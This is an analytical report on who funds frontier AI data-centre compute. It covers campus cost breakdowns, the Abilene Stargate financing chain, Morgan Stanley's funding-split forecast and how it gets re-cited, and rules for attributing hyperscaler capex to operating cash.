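# Estimating who funds frontier AI compute: operating cash, debt, private credit, equity and state money

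## What AI compute costs and whose money pays for it

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. It consists of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the data centres that supply them with electricity and cooling. Much of the spending on it comes from the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller firms whose business is renting out AI chips. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train some of the world's most capable models. Google and Meta are both hyperscalers and frontier developers.

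Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Not all of this spending is on AI. Companies report their total capex every quarter, but they don't report which purchases they funded with earnings and which with borrowed money, so that has to be estimated.

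### What one campus costs

A representative campus for training AI models costs roughly $8.2 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). It draws 200 megawatts (MW), about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use.

| Item | Basis | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre facility | 200 MW at $11 million per MW | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Extra power infrastructure | substations, high-voltage lines, grid connection | $0.4 billion | 5% |
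| IT equipment | 70% of 200 MW at $40 million per MW | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Total | | $8.2 billion | 100% |

About two-thirds of the campus's cost is equipment inside the building. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides *Data Centers* (March 2026) break down that equipment spending: 70% for GPU servers, 15% for the network that connects them, 7% for storage, and the rest for racks, assembly and ordinary processors. The GPU servers cost about $3.9 billion, nearly half the total for the campus.

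The September draft of the paper also calculates the $5.6 billion from the site's power supply. Of the 200 MW entering the site, about 167 MW reach the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads use the rest. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 142 kW, so the site can power about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, excluding the rest of the IT system. The agreement between the two estimates is only mildly reassuring, because the same author made both.

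The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's estimates, in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, differ from Van Nieuwerburgh's almost entirely on the cost of equipment. The firm put the shell of an AI data centre at $8–14 million per megawatt, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million is in the middle of that range. With GPUs and servers included, the firm's range is $21–31 million per megawatt, while Van Nieuwerburgh's campus works out at $41 million. Some of that gap may reflect different generations of chips. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, use a rule of thumb of one quarter of the total for the structure and three quarters for IT equipment (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). Cleary Gottlieb's range for the physical and electrical part is 30–50%. Two-thirds is a fair central figure for the equipment share, but the estimates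 vary too much to give it to the nearest percentage point.

### One dollar in Abilene, Texas

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and nearly every link in the chain there belongs to a different company.

An insurance company might put a dollar into a fund run by Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager. The fund would then put it into a joint venture with Crusoe, a data centre developer, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a smaller investment firm. Crusoe (2025) described this as a $15 billion venture to construct eight buildings. Bank loans cover about 63% of that sum. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis's *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025). *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*, published by CommercialSearch, reported that a JPMorgan-led consortium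 then lent $7.1 billion for the second.

The venture leases the buildings to Oracle for 15 years. Oracle then brings in the racks of Nvidia chips, and the research firm Sacra dates the first deliveries to June 2025. The insurer's money therefore paid for concrete, cooling and cabling, while the money for the chips came in at the next stage, with Oracle.

OpenAI, the frontier developer, rents the finished computing power from Oracle's cloud business. This arrangement is common. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres and buy cloud services instead. Developers earn their revenue from subscriptions and from metered access to their models. A subscriber pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays rent to the joint venture, the venture pays its banks, and Blue Owl's investors get a share of what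 remains. When OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover its cloud bill, it has to make up the difference with money from its own investors.

The chain can be much shorter. Google owns data centres, trains models in them and sells the results itself. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, with no cloud company in between (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

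Money can also flow back to the company that invested it, which is called "circular financing". Carpinelli and colleagues count over $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI has been a large customer of Microsoft's cloud. The same dollar can therefore appear as Microsoft's operating cash, then as OpenAI's equity, then as Microsoft's revenue, and counting it each time overstates total funding.

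### The sources of money

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in during a period, before it buys long-lived assets. At Meta, most of it comes from advertising. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, the spending on those assets. A company with operating cash flow of $100 billion that spends $110 billion on data centres has free cash flow of minus $10 billion.

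Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Its operations did not generate enough cash that quarter to cover its capital spending, so the difference had to come from savings or outside funding. Meta still held over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, which makes the shortfall less alarming. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five hyperscalers will together spend more than $800 billion on capex in 2026, which would be the first year that their capex is larger than the cash their operations bring in.

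Money from outside the company, or external finance, comes as debt or as equity. Debt has several forms.

A bond is a tradable promise to repay that a company sells to many investors. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A bank loan comes from one bank or a group of banks, like the $7.1 billion loan at Abilene. In private credit, funds and other non-bank lenders negotiate a loan directly with the borrower and usually keep it until it falls due. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies average $169 million, nearly double the average for other borrowers.

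Securitised debt is issued through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own certain assets and borrow against them. In the version that Van Nieuwerburgh's slides describe, the vehicle buys GPUs and leases them to a cloud company. It sells bonds and repays the bondholders out of the rent. Bonds of this kind are called asset-backed securities (ABS), or commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) if they are backed by commercial mortgages.

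Some deals don't fit neatly into one of these categories. In October 2025, a special-purpose vehicle borrowed $27.3 billion to build Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. The debt is legally a bond, but its distribution was limited, and a single asset manager, PIMCO, bought nearly $18 billion of it. One analyst might count the $27.3 billion as corporate bonds and another as private credit.

A company raises equity by selling shares, and it never has to repay the money. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. Venture equity is equity in a young private company. The venture firm Founders Fund, for instance, backs Crusoe, as Asplund notes in *Unmentioned Stargate partner*. Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings. MGX, a technology investor that Abu Dhabi's sovereign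 fund Mubadala helped found, was among the first equity backers of Stargate.

Finally, governments contribute money. The US CHIPS and Science Act subsidises chip factories, one step before anyone buys chips for a data centre. American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. These exemptions are public support, but they reduce the buyer's bill, so they don't appear in a tally of who paid what.

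### Why lenders treat chips and buildings differently

The tenant usually owns the IT equipment and the landlord provides the building and its power supply, according to a Princeton summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh. The landlord can borrow heavily because lenders see a building with a long lease to a company like Microsoft much like any other good property, and the building's electrical equipment can last 30 years or more.

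Van Nieuwerburgh's slides give GPUs a useful life of four to six years, with a high risk that newer chips make them obsolete sooner. A ten-year loan against chips that last five years would be backed by nearly worthless collateral for its second half. According to the Bank of England, debt for AI investment has tended to run for more than ten years, and most of it has paid for buildings and facilities, not the servers and chips inside them. Hyperscalers have mostly bought the chips with their own money.

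In a March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh put borrowing against the physical assets at 70–80% of their value. If the landlord of the $8.2 billion campus borrows 75% of the $2.6 billion for the building and power, or $1.95 billion, and the tenant pays for all $5.6 billion of equipment out of earnings, debt covers 24% of the campus's total cost.

Now let the tenant borrow for the equipment as well. CoreWeave financed 70% of the cost of its GPUs in a recent $2.6 billion loan, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, a financial newsletter. Apply that percentage to the campus's whole equipment bill and debt rises by another $3.9 billion, to 72% of the total. The building and its mortgage haven't changed at all. (Even the 24% assumes that the tenant really did pay from earnings, and not from a bond it had sold the month before.)

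Loans secured by chips are no longer unusual. Cape Fear Advisors lists several that closed in 2026, with terms of around four and a half years, close to the life of the hardware. The Bank of England cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding within five years. If lenders supply much of that, the older pattern, in which companies borrowed for buildings and paid for chips themselves, will be a poor guide to how compute is funded.

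### Who spends, who supplies the money and who bears the loss

"Who funds AI?" can mean any of these three things, and people slide between them constantly.

At Abilene, the joint venture pays for the buildings and Oracle pays for the chips. The money comes from Blue Owl's investors, JPMorgan's consortium, Crusoe's shareholders and whoever financed Oracle. Oracle is the most exposed to OpenAI's failure. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss because it would still owe rent for the rest of its 15-year lease. Blue Owl's investors would be in trouble only if Oracle stopped paying too, and the banks would normally lose money only after those investors did.

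A company can bear some of the risk of funding AI compute without having spent or lent anything. *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers a July 2026 report that Nvidia might guarantee a loan of that size. Nvidia would then have to pay if the borrower couldn't, but the guarantee wouldn't appear in Nvidia's capex or in any list of lenders.

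The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure from obligations of this sort at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, as EconoTimes reported in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That is around five times their projected capex for 2026. The $4 trillion should not be read as money that anyone has supplied.

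Central banks care most about the losses. In July the Bank of England modelled a collapse in AI valuations in which US shares fell 45% over six quarters and UK output dropped by 2.2 percentage points. It judged the economic damage no worse than in stress tests that UK banks had already withstood. By November it sounded less comfortable, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report*. Investors are more immediately worried about how long outside money will keep coming and on what terms. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day in October 2026 after it raised the bottom of its spending forecast, even though its revenue had beaten expectations.

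A third group asks whether financial rules could slow or steer the development of frontier AI, so it cares most about who supplies the money. Authorities that supervise banks and insurers might have some hold over a developer that depends on loans from them, but rules for lenders won't affect a hyperscaler that pays out of advertising revenue. This group needs to know who funds frontier training compute, which is much narrower than the data-centre boom. It covers the research, experiments and training runs for the most capable models, but not the computing that serves users. The Morgan Stanley forecasts that both the Bank of England and Van Nieuwerburgh rely on don't separate it out.

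## The published estimates and how they were calculated

A funding share means little unless the total is stated, and forecasters have used very different totals. In July 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that private credit would supply $800 billion for data centres by the end of 2028. The same $800 billion is 28% of all the data-centre spending in its forecast, 53% of the part it expected outsiders to finance, and 70% of the borrowing.

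In *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025) built that forecast from the bank's models of power demand, chip costs and company cash flows. Many later statements about who funds AI are based on it.

### Choosing the total

Patkar and colleagues counted spending on data centres worldwide. The consultancy McKinsey counted only AI data centres but looked further ahead, to 2030, in the forecast that MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) reproduces. Goldman Sachs and the OECD added up spending by particular companies. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is the largest, even though it covers only American data centres.

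| Forecast | Spending counted | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | data centres worldwide, for AI and other work | 2025–28 | $2.9 trillion |
| OECD | nine firms | 2026–30 | $4.1 trillion |
| McKinsey, baseline | data centres worldwide, for AI only | 2025–30 | $5.2 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | hyperscalers | 2025–30 | $5.3 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026 draft | US data centres and their power connections | 2026–32 | $8.2 trillion |

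Much of the difference between the totals comes from the number of years they cover. Morgan Stanley's total averages $0.72 trillion a year, the OECD's $0.82 trillion and Goldman Sachs's $0.88 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's averages just over $1 trillion a year over the eight years he uses, although the capacity he is pricing is for a seven-year period. A summary of a talk he gave the same month gives the period as "roughly a decade", which would lower the average to $0.82 trillion.

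Adding up spending by company also covers different things from adding it up by data centre. The joint venture's buildings at Abilene belong in a worldwide data-centre total but not in Oracle's capex, because Oracle rents them. Oracle's chips there belong in both. A company total can also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's parcel warehouses.

Morgan Stanley's total includes about $425 billion for data centres that do ordinary computing. Without that spending, the AI total is roughly $2.5 trillion, but the bank published no funding split for that amount. In the published estimate, hyperscalers' cash covers 48% of the full total. Cash would cover 40% of the AI part if it paid for all the ordinary computing, and 57% if it paid for none of it.

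Patkar and colleagues excluded power infrastructure, which they thought would cost at least another $300 billion. If outsiders paid for all of it, the hyperscalers' cash share would fall from 48% to 44%. Van Nieuwerburgh's total includes power infrastructure, which makes up about 5% of it.

His American total is two and a half times Morgan Stanley's on a yearly basis, and power is too small an item to explain the gap. The bank's figure is $1.6 trillion for the US over four years. About half of the difference comes from capacity, because his estimate includes 25 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres a year and the bank's includes 16. The other half comes from price. He puts the full cost at $41 million per megawatt, while the bank's American figures average $25 million. The bank expected the cost of AI chips and servers to fall from $19.2 million per megawatt in 2024 to $13.7 million in 2028,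 whereas his campus needs $28 million of IT equipment per megawatt. Excluding power, the American AI data centres in the bank's forecast would cost about $2.0 trillion at his prices instead of $1.4 trillion.

His capacity figure is the less reliable of the two inputs. It assumes that as much as 200 GW of announced and planned American projects will be built, and the country has about 50 GW today. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board used project-level data on the same market and found announced plans worth over $1 trillion in autumn 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh's buildings would cost $2.2 trillion without any equipment. Plans may have grown a great deal in the months between the two papers, but a total that includes every announced project is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

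Morgan Stanley's total is more useful than the others for estimating who funds AI compute because the bank also published a full split by source, but that doesn't make it the correct total.

### Morgan Stanley's split, line by line

Patkar and colleagues started from a forecast that generative AI would use 686 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 29 in 2023. They used their power forecasts to work out how many megawatts of data centres would open each year, then multiplied by a cost per megawatt for the building and another for the chips and servers, using estimates for more than 35 types of AI chip. That gave $1.3 trillion for buildings and $1.6 trillion for hardware. They then divided the $2.9 trillion total among five sources of funding.

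| Source | Amount | Share | How the bank got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | $1.4 trillion | 48% | forecast capex of $1.6 trillion, minus the corporate debt below |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% | 70% of what the other lines leave unfunded |
| Private equity, venture capital, sovereign money and other | $350 billion | 12% | 30% of what the other lines leave unfunded |
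| Corporate debt | $200 billion | 7% | a judgement, checked against the size of the bond market |
| Securitised debt | $150 billion | 5% | a rising share of new US capacity |

Only the last two lines began as direct estimates of a funding source. The bank calculated the others by subtraction, and together those residuals make up 88% of the total.

**Operating cash.** The bank's equity analysts forecast that the hyperscalers would spend almost $1.6 trillion on capex over the four years. Patkar and colleagues subtracted the $200 billion they expected the companies to borrow and counted the rest as cash. A different attribution rule would give a different share. They also acknowledged that some of the $1.6 trillion has nothing to do with AI or data centres. Any such spending, for example on parcel warehouses, makes the cash estimate too high.

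The timing also differs, because the $2.9 trillion total includes each data centre's cost in the year it opens, while companies record capex as they spend it. In a boom, companies will spend much more in 2028 on data centres that open in 2029 than they spent in 2024 on those that opened in 2025. So the total leaves out much spending that the capex forecast includes, and the cash share looks larger than it would if both dated spending the same way.

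**Corporate debt.** The bank used two methods to estimate how much more Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could borrow. The first method estimated that they could borrow $534 billion before crossing the debt levels at which the rating agency S&P might downgrade them. The second assumed that bond investors would not want to hold much more debt from any one of them than they already held from AT&T or Comcast, the largest borrowers outside finance. With a cap of $85 billion each, the three could borrow $146 billion more in total.

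Patkar and colleagues settled on $200 billion, a figure they call a "plug", mainly because they thought the companies didn't want to borrow more. Shareholders might value a technology company less if it borrowed heavily for data centres. As a check, they calculated that another $200 billion would raise technology's share of the US investment-grade bond index, which tracks the debt of financially strong companies, from 9.6% to about 12%. That shows the market could absorb the sum, but companies might still choose not to issue that much.

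If the plug were $146 billion, operating cash would cover 50% of the total. At $534 billion it would cover 37%.

The estimate for **securitised debt** is the best supported. Data-centre owners had sold about $53 billion of securitised bonds in the US since 2018, backed by roughly 4 GW of the country's 42 GW of installed capacity. The bank assumed that the securitised share of new capacity would rise from just under 10% to as much as 25% by 2028, and it forecast $62 billion of bonds for that year. A quarter of the 21 GW due to open in the US in 2028 is 5.3 GW, so the bonds would come to $11.7 million per megawatt, close to the $12 million the bank allows for an AI data-centre building. The forecasts for the four years total $150 billion.

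However, owners often use the proceeds of a bond sale to repay the construction loan on the same building. A construction loan made in 2026 and a bond sold in 2028 may therefore be two stages of funding for one data centre.

The funding sources above add up to $1.75 trillion, which leaves $1.15 trillion of the $2.9 trillion total. Patkar and colleagues assigned 70% of the remainder to private credit and 30% to other capital.

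Common lending practice and specific deals supported the ratio. Lenders on data centres and other commercial property often advance 70–80% of the value. A partnership that includes BlackRock and Microsoft planned to raise $30 billion of equity to support up to $100 billion of investment. Stargate's backers planned to fund 10–20% of each site with equity, and loans covered about 63% of the Abilene venture. If loans covered the same share of the whole remainder as at Abilene, private credit would come to about $720 billion. At Stargate's planned ratio, it would come to $920 billion or more.

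But these precedents show how much of a project borrowing can cover, and private credit is only one kind of borrowing. The Abilene loans came from banks. The bank that chose the 70% ratio defines private credit loosely enough in one passage to include construction loans, but in another it requires a non-bank lender, and its "other capital" line explicitly includes bank lending. A loan like Abilene's is therefore used as evidence for the 70%, but could itself be counted in the 30%.

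The ratio is also a property lender's, so it suits buildings better than chips. Patkar and colleagues cite an estimate from the investment firm Apollo that hyperscalers typically build 20–45% of their data-centre capacity themselves, so part of their $1.6 trillion of capex goes on buildings. The forecast leaves $1.3 trillion of spending outside that capex, equal to the whole bill for buildings. Since hyperscalers pay for some of the buildings, some of the $1.3 trillion has to pay for chips.

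### How the lines move together

The split comes down to two subtractions:

- operating cash = hyperscaler capex − corporate debt
- remainder = total − hyperscaler capex − securitised debt

Corporate debt doesn't appear in the second calculation, so if hyperscalers sold $500 billion of bonds instead of $200 billion, the private credit estimate wouldn't change. The cash estimate would fall by $300 billion, and the bank's headline "financing gap" would grow from $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion, even though the hyperscalers were building the same data centres and everyone else was raising the same amount of money.

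A small error in the total produces a much larger percentage error in the private credit estimate. Suppose the $2.9 trillion is 10% too low and the hyperscalers' capex forecast is right. The extra $290 billion would all be added to the remainder, and private credit would cover 70% of it, raising the private credit estimate by 25%, from about $800 billion to just over $1 trillion. If hyperscalers instead spent an extra $300 billion themselves and the total stayed the same, private credit would fall to about $600 billion.

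Patkar and colleagues say the long-range projections involve "admittedly some guesswork" and call the 70/30 split a fairly simplistic assumption. Other people tend to omit these caveats when they quote the number.

### What the "gap" measures

The bank's equity analysts expected the hyperscalers' operations to bring in almost $3 trillion over the same four years, about as much as the expected worldwide spending on data centres, so the $1.5 trillion financing gap does not necessarily mean a shortage of money.

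On those forecasts, the companies would spend $1.6 trillion of that cash on capex and return about $550 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, leaving about $700 billion. Spending all of the leftover cash on data centres would cut the gap to $800 billion, and cancelling the payments to shareholders as well would cut it to $250 billion. Patkar and colleagues didn't expect either, because they thought the companies would want to keep paying shareholders, hold money for acquisitions and build up a reserve.

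The prices they quote support the same conclusion. A hyperscaler could borrow in the bond market at around 5%, while the annual rent on a developer's data centre was 7–10% of its upfront cost. Companies that lease anyway presumably do so for another reason, such as speed or keeping the debt off their balance sheets.

Hyperscalers' unwillingness to spend explains only part of the $1.5 trillion gap. Many of the data centres in a worldwide total will belong to neoclouds, property developers, or governments and companies that run their own. They have to raise money whether or not hyperscalers have cash to spare. The bank's figures don't separate these owners' spending from spending that hyperscalers could have funded but preferred not to. This matters when using the gap to measure how much the AI industry depends on lenders. If credit became scarce, a hyperscaler that leases by preference could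 go back to its own cash, but a neocloud couldn't.

### The 2026 update

Morgan Stanley has since revised its forecast, and the Bank of England published the new split in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The revised forecast covers 2026 to 2028, one year less than the original.

| Source | July 2025 forecast, for 2025–28 | Updated forecast, for 2026–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | $1.4 trillion | no separate line |
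| Equity | part of the $350 billion of other capital | $1.46 trillion |
| Private credit | $800 billion | $700 billion |
| Investment-grade corporate debt | $200 billion | $650 billion |
| High-yield corporate debt | no separate line | $150 billion |
| Securitised debt | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| Loans | part of the $350 billion of other capital | $50 billion |
| Total | $2.9 trillion | $3.21 trillion |

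(High-yield debt comes from companies with weaker credit ratings, which have to pay more interest.)

The new figures total $3.21 trillion, of which $1.75 trillion, or 55%, is debt. The chart doesn't make clear what this total covers. Its heading describes the total as the external financing need for data centres, but its footnote describes it as capital expenditure by hyperscalers and everyone else, broken down by funding source. If the footnote is right, the $1.46 trillion of equity must include the hyperscalers' operating cash. If the heading is right, the chart leaves that cash out.

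Whether debt's share rises or falls between the two forecasts depends on how cash is counted. If cash counts as equity, debt's share of all spending rises from 40% in the first forecast to 55% in the second, but its share of outside money alone falls from 77% to 55%.

Neither reading fits the figures well. Raising $1.46 trillion from outside shareholders in three years would take about 17 share sales the size of Alphabet's $85 billion one, which favours the footnote. But three years of capex at the rate Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect for 2026, with no growth, would come to about $2.2 trillion. Even if the entire $650 billion of investment-grade debt went towards that, cash would have to cover over $1.5 trillion, which is more than the whole equity line. Some of that capex isn't for data centres, so the footnote might still be right, but the amount would have to be large if spending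 keeps growing.

Vishal Khanduja, who manages bond investments at Morgan Stanley's asset-management arm, said in October that estimates of AI capex for 2027 had roughly doubled since 2025, from about $700 billion to $1.4 trillion, according to Eastmoney's *摩根士丹利Vishal Khanduja：预计全球AI数据中心投资规模达5万亿美元* (2026). The earlier figure is close to the $702 billion that Patkar and colleagues gave for AI data centres in 2027. If capex in 2027 alone is now expected to reach $1.4 trillion, $3.21 trillion is rather small for three years of spending from every source.

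Until this is settled, any operating-cash share taken from the update is unreliable. The change in the type of debt is more certain because it holds under either reading. The estimate for investment-grade corporate debt has more than tripled, though over a shorter period, while the estimate for private credit has fallen from $800 billion to $700 billion. In 2025 the bank expected bonds to play a small role because hyperscalers would be reluctant to borrow in their own names. A year later it expected investment-grade bonds to supply nearly as much as private credit.

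The Bank of England also cited a Barclays projection that hyperscalers would meet $240 billion of their 2026 investment needs by selling investment-grade debt, more than Morgan Stanley had first estimated for four years. Morningstar reported that by November the Bank's own estimate for the year had passed $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

That November figure is the closest to an official number from autumn 2026, but it covers only one source of money in one year. The Bank's $4 trillion figure for potential exposure and JP Morgan's $2 trillion estimate for AI chips can't be used to work out each source's share of the funding either.

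### One estimate, many citations

An academic paper, a central bank's report, a market note and testimony to the US Senate appear to confirm Morgan Stanley's split, but nearly all of the figures they give are Morgan Stanley's own.

Van Nieuwerburgh, citing Morgan Stanley, writes that the investment is roughly 60% equity and 40% debt. Morgan Stanley's table gives this split if operating cash and other capital count as equity ($1.75 trillion) and private credit, corporate debt and securitised debt count as debt ($1.15 trillion). Most of this "equity" is profit that hyperscalers reinvest, not money raised from shareholders. It also includes any bank loans in the "other capital" line. If that whole line were loans, debt would be 52% of the total.

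His point that buildings carry far more debt than chips usefully corrects how people read the split, but it isn't independent evidence for its numbers. His $8.2 trillion total is arguably more independent, because he starts from announced capacity and his own estimate of what a campus costs.

The Bank of England's chart is also Morgan Stanley's work, as the Bank says. Continuum Economics' *AI Optimism and Credit Markets* reprints the chart with both names in the source line, so readers might well mistake it for a central bank's estimate that an investment bank had corroborated.

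Other retellings changed the forecast's meaning. Dolan wrote in *AI and gravity-defying US GDP*, a column from the week the forecast came out, that companies would have to cover the $1.5 trillion gap with debt. But Patkar and colleagues had put $350 billion of it under private equity, venture capital, sovereign money and other sources. Dolan also spread the spending over three years, which gave an annual figure close to the $950 billion that S&P 500 companies spent in 2024. The forecast covers four calendar years, averages about $720 billion a year and reaches $900 billion only in 2028.

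Testimony to the Senate banking committee in June 2026 departed further from Morgan Stanley's figures. West (2026) said the bank projected that Big Tech companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. The original $2.9 trillion covered everyone's data centres, including $1.6 trillion for the hyperscalers'. Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers' operations to generate almost $3 trillion in cash, of which they would use half. West's version implies that the companies can't afford their plans, but on the original figures they could pay for all of their own capex and have over $1 trillion left.

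Cleary Gottlieb's two ranges for the cost of an AI data centre, with and without chips, are also identical to those in Patkar and colleagues. Two teams working separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same four numbers. The law firm's ranges probably come from the bank, so they can't serve as a check on the bank's total.

Morgan Stanley, the original source, discloses that it does and seeks business with companies its research covers. Its July 2025 report also identifies asset managers and banks that stand to gain from the growth of private credit. These potential conflicts of interest are ordinary for bank research and don't make the forecast wrong, but they are a reason to want a second estimate from someone else.

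Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, concluded that the size of the investment ahead would push companies from operating cash towards debt, with private credit growing fast. Their conclusion agrees with Morgan Stanley's on the direction of the shift, but it doesn't establish that private credit's share is 28% rather than 18%.

The OECD estimated that, in the Bank of England's words, "the share of private credit financing AI investment" rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. This could mean that private credit paid for 34% of AI investment, somewhat above Morgan Stanley's 28%. It could equally mean that 34% of private credit went to AI, which would not show how much of AI investment private credit paid for. An analyst would need total private lending and total AI spending for that year to convert the second kind of share into the first.

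## Measuring how much is paid from operating cash

Morgan Stanley's figure for operating cash is a forecast. For past periods, anyone can calculate the figure from the companies' published accounts. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on an attribution rule, a convention for deciding which of a company's sources of money paid for its capex.

### Finding the numbers in a cash-flow statement

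A cash-flow statement sorts the money entering and leaving a company into three groups. Operating activities cover receipts from customers minus wages, suppliers' bills, interest and tax. Investing activities include purchases of property and equipment (capex). Financing activities include new bonds and shares, debt repayments, dividends and share buybacks.

American companies report cash flow as a running total for the year, so an analyst has to calculate the latest four quarters from three numbers. Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion in cash in 2025. They generated $112.3 billion in the first nine months of that year and $127.1 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Subtracting the 2025 nine-month figure from the full-year total and adding the 2026 figure gives just over $179.5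 billion, which matches the total that OpenCapital compiles from Alphabet's filings.

A cash flow statement doesn't show which source of money paid for which use, because cash from advertisers and bondholders mixes in the same accounts.

### Three attribution rules

Suppose a company generates 100 in operating cash (C) and raises 20 in outside money (E) by selling bonds. In the same year, it spends 90 on capex (K) and pays shareholders 30 (D) through dividends and buybacks, which uses all 120.

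| Attribution rule | Formula | Calculation | Share of capex paid from cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex comes first | C ÷ K, up to 100% | 100 covers all 90 | 100% |
| Every use draws on all sources in proportion | C ÷ (C + E) | 100 ÷ 120 | 83% |
| Shareholders come first | (C − D) ÷ K, up to 100% | 70 ÷ 90 | 78% |

Choosing between these requires knowing what the company would have done without the bonds. If it would have cut its buybacks by 20, the bonds in effect paid for buybacks, and cash paid for all the data centres. If it would have built less, the bonds paid for data centres. The accounts can't show which is right, because they record only what happened. The proportional rule doesn't require guessing the company's priorities, but few finance directors would say it describes how they make decisions.

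As a shortcut, many analysts subtract borrowing from capex. In the example this gives the same 78% as paying shareholders first, because the company's bank balance didn't change. The two methods give different results when a company is building up savings. Patkar and colleagues expected the hyperscalers to have about $700 billion left over after capex and payments to shareholders, so under a strict shareholders-first rule, operating cash would have covered all $1.6 trillion of capex. They instead subtracted the $200 billion of bonds, which assumes that every borrowed dollar goes into capex.

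That choice affects the most widely quoted estimate in the field. Under the bank's forecasts, operating cash covers 48% of the $2.9 trillion total if all the bonds go into capex, 52% under the proportional rule, and 55% if cash pays for capex first.

The three rules give different results only when a company pays its shareholders or raises more money than it needs. Otherwise, all three reduce to C ÷ K, so the choice of rule should matter less as hyperscalers cut their buybacks.

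### Applying the rules to the hyperscalers

Amazon is the easiest case because it pays no dividend and has rarely bought back shares. Both halves of the table below use company results. Amazon's capex is its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, and Alphabet's is the sum of its quarterly figures. The final column assumes that operating cash goes to capex before any other use.

| Company and period | Operating cash | Capex | Cash share |
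|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | 100% |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 80% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $164.7 billion | about $91 billion | 100% |
| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | $179.6 billion | $159.8 billion | 100% |

Amazon (2025) reported free cash flow of $14.8 billion for the first of its two periods, and Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the second. Because Amazon paid nothing to shareholders, all three rules give 80%, provided it raised only what it needed. Any extra borrowing would lower the figure under the proportional rule.

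Alphabet's two scores of 100% are less informative. In 2025 it could have paid its shareholders about $73 billion and still covered all of its capex from operating cash. In the year to September 2026 that margin was under $20 billion. Under the proportional rule, the latest score is at most 81%, because Alphabet raised $41.1 billion in outside funding in the third quarter alone.

The rules give very different results for that quarter. Rijo gives operating cash of $42.3 billion, capex of $51.4 billion, $28.7 billion of new notes (a type of bond), $12.4 billion of new shares and no buybacks. Operating cash covered 82% of capex if capex is counted first. The share is slightly lower if shareholders are counted first, because each $1 billion of dividends reduces it by about two percentage points. The proportional rule gives only 51%, because it treats all the money Alphabet raised as spent within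 the quarter, even though that was over four times its $9.1 billion shortfall. The 82% figure describes much better how Alphabet paid for that quarter's data centres.

Across the four largest companies, the quarter looked like this:

| July to September 2026 | Capex | Free cash flow | Cash share, capex first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | 56% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 82% |
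| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 94% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | +$18.6 billion | 100% |

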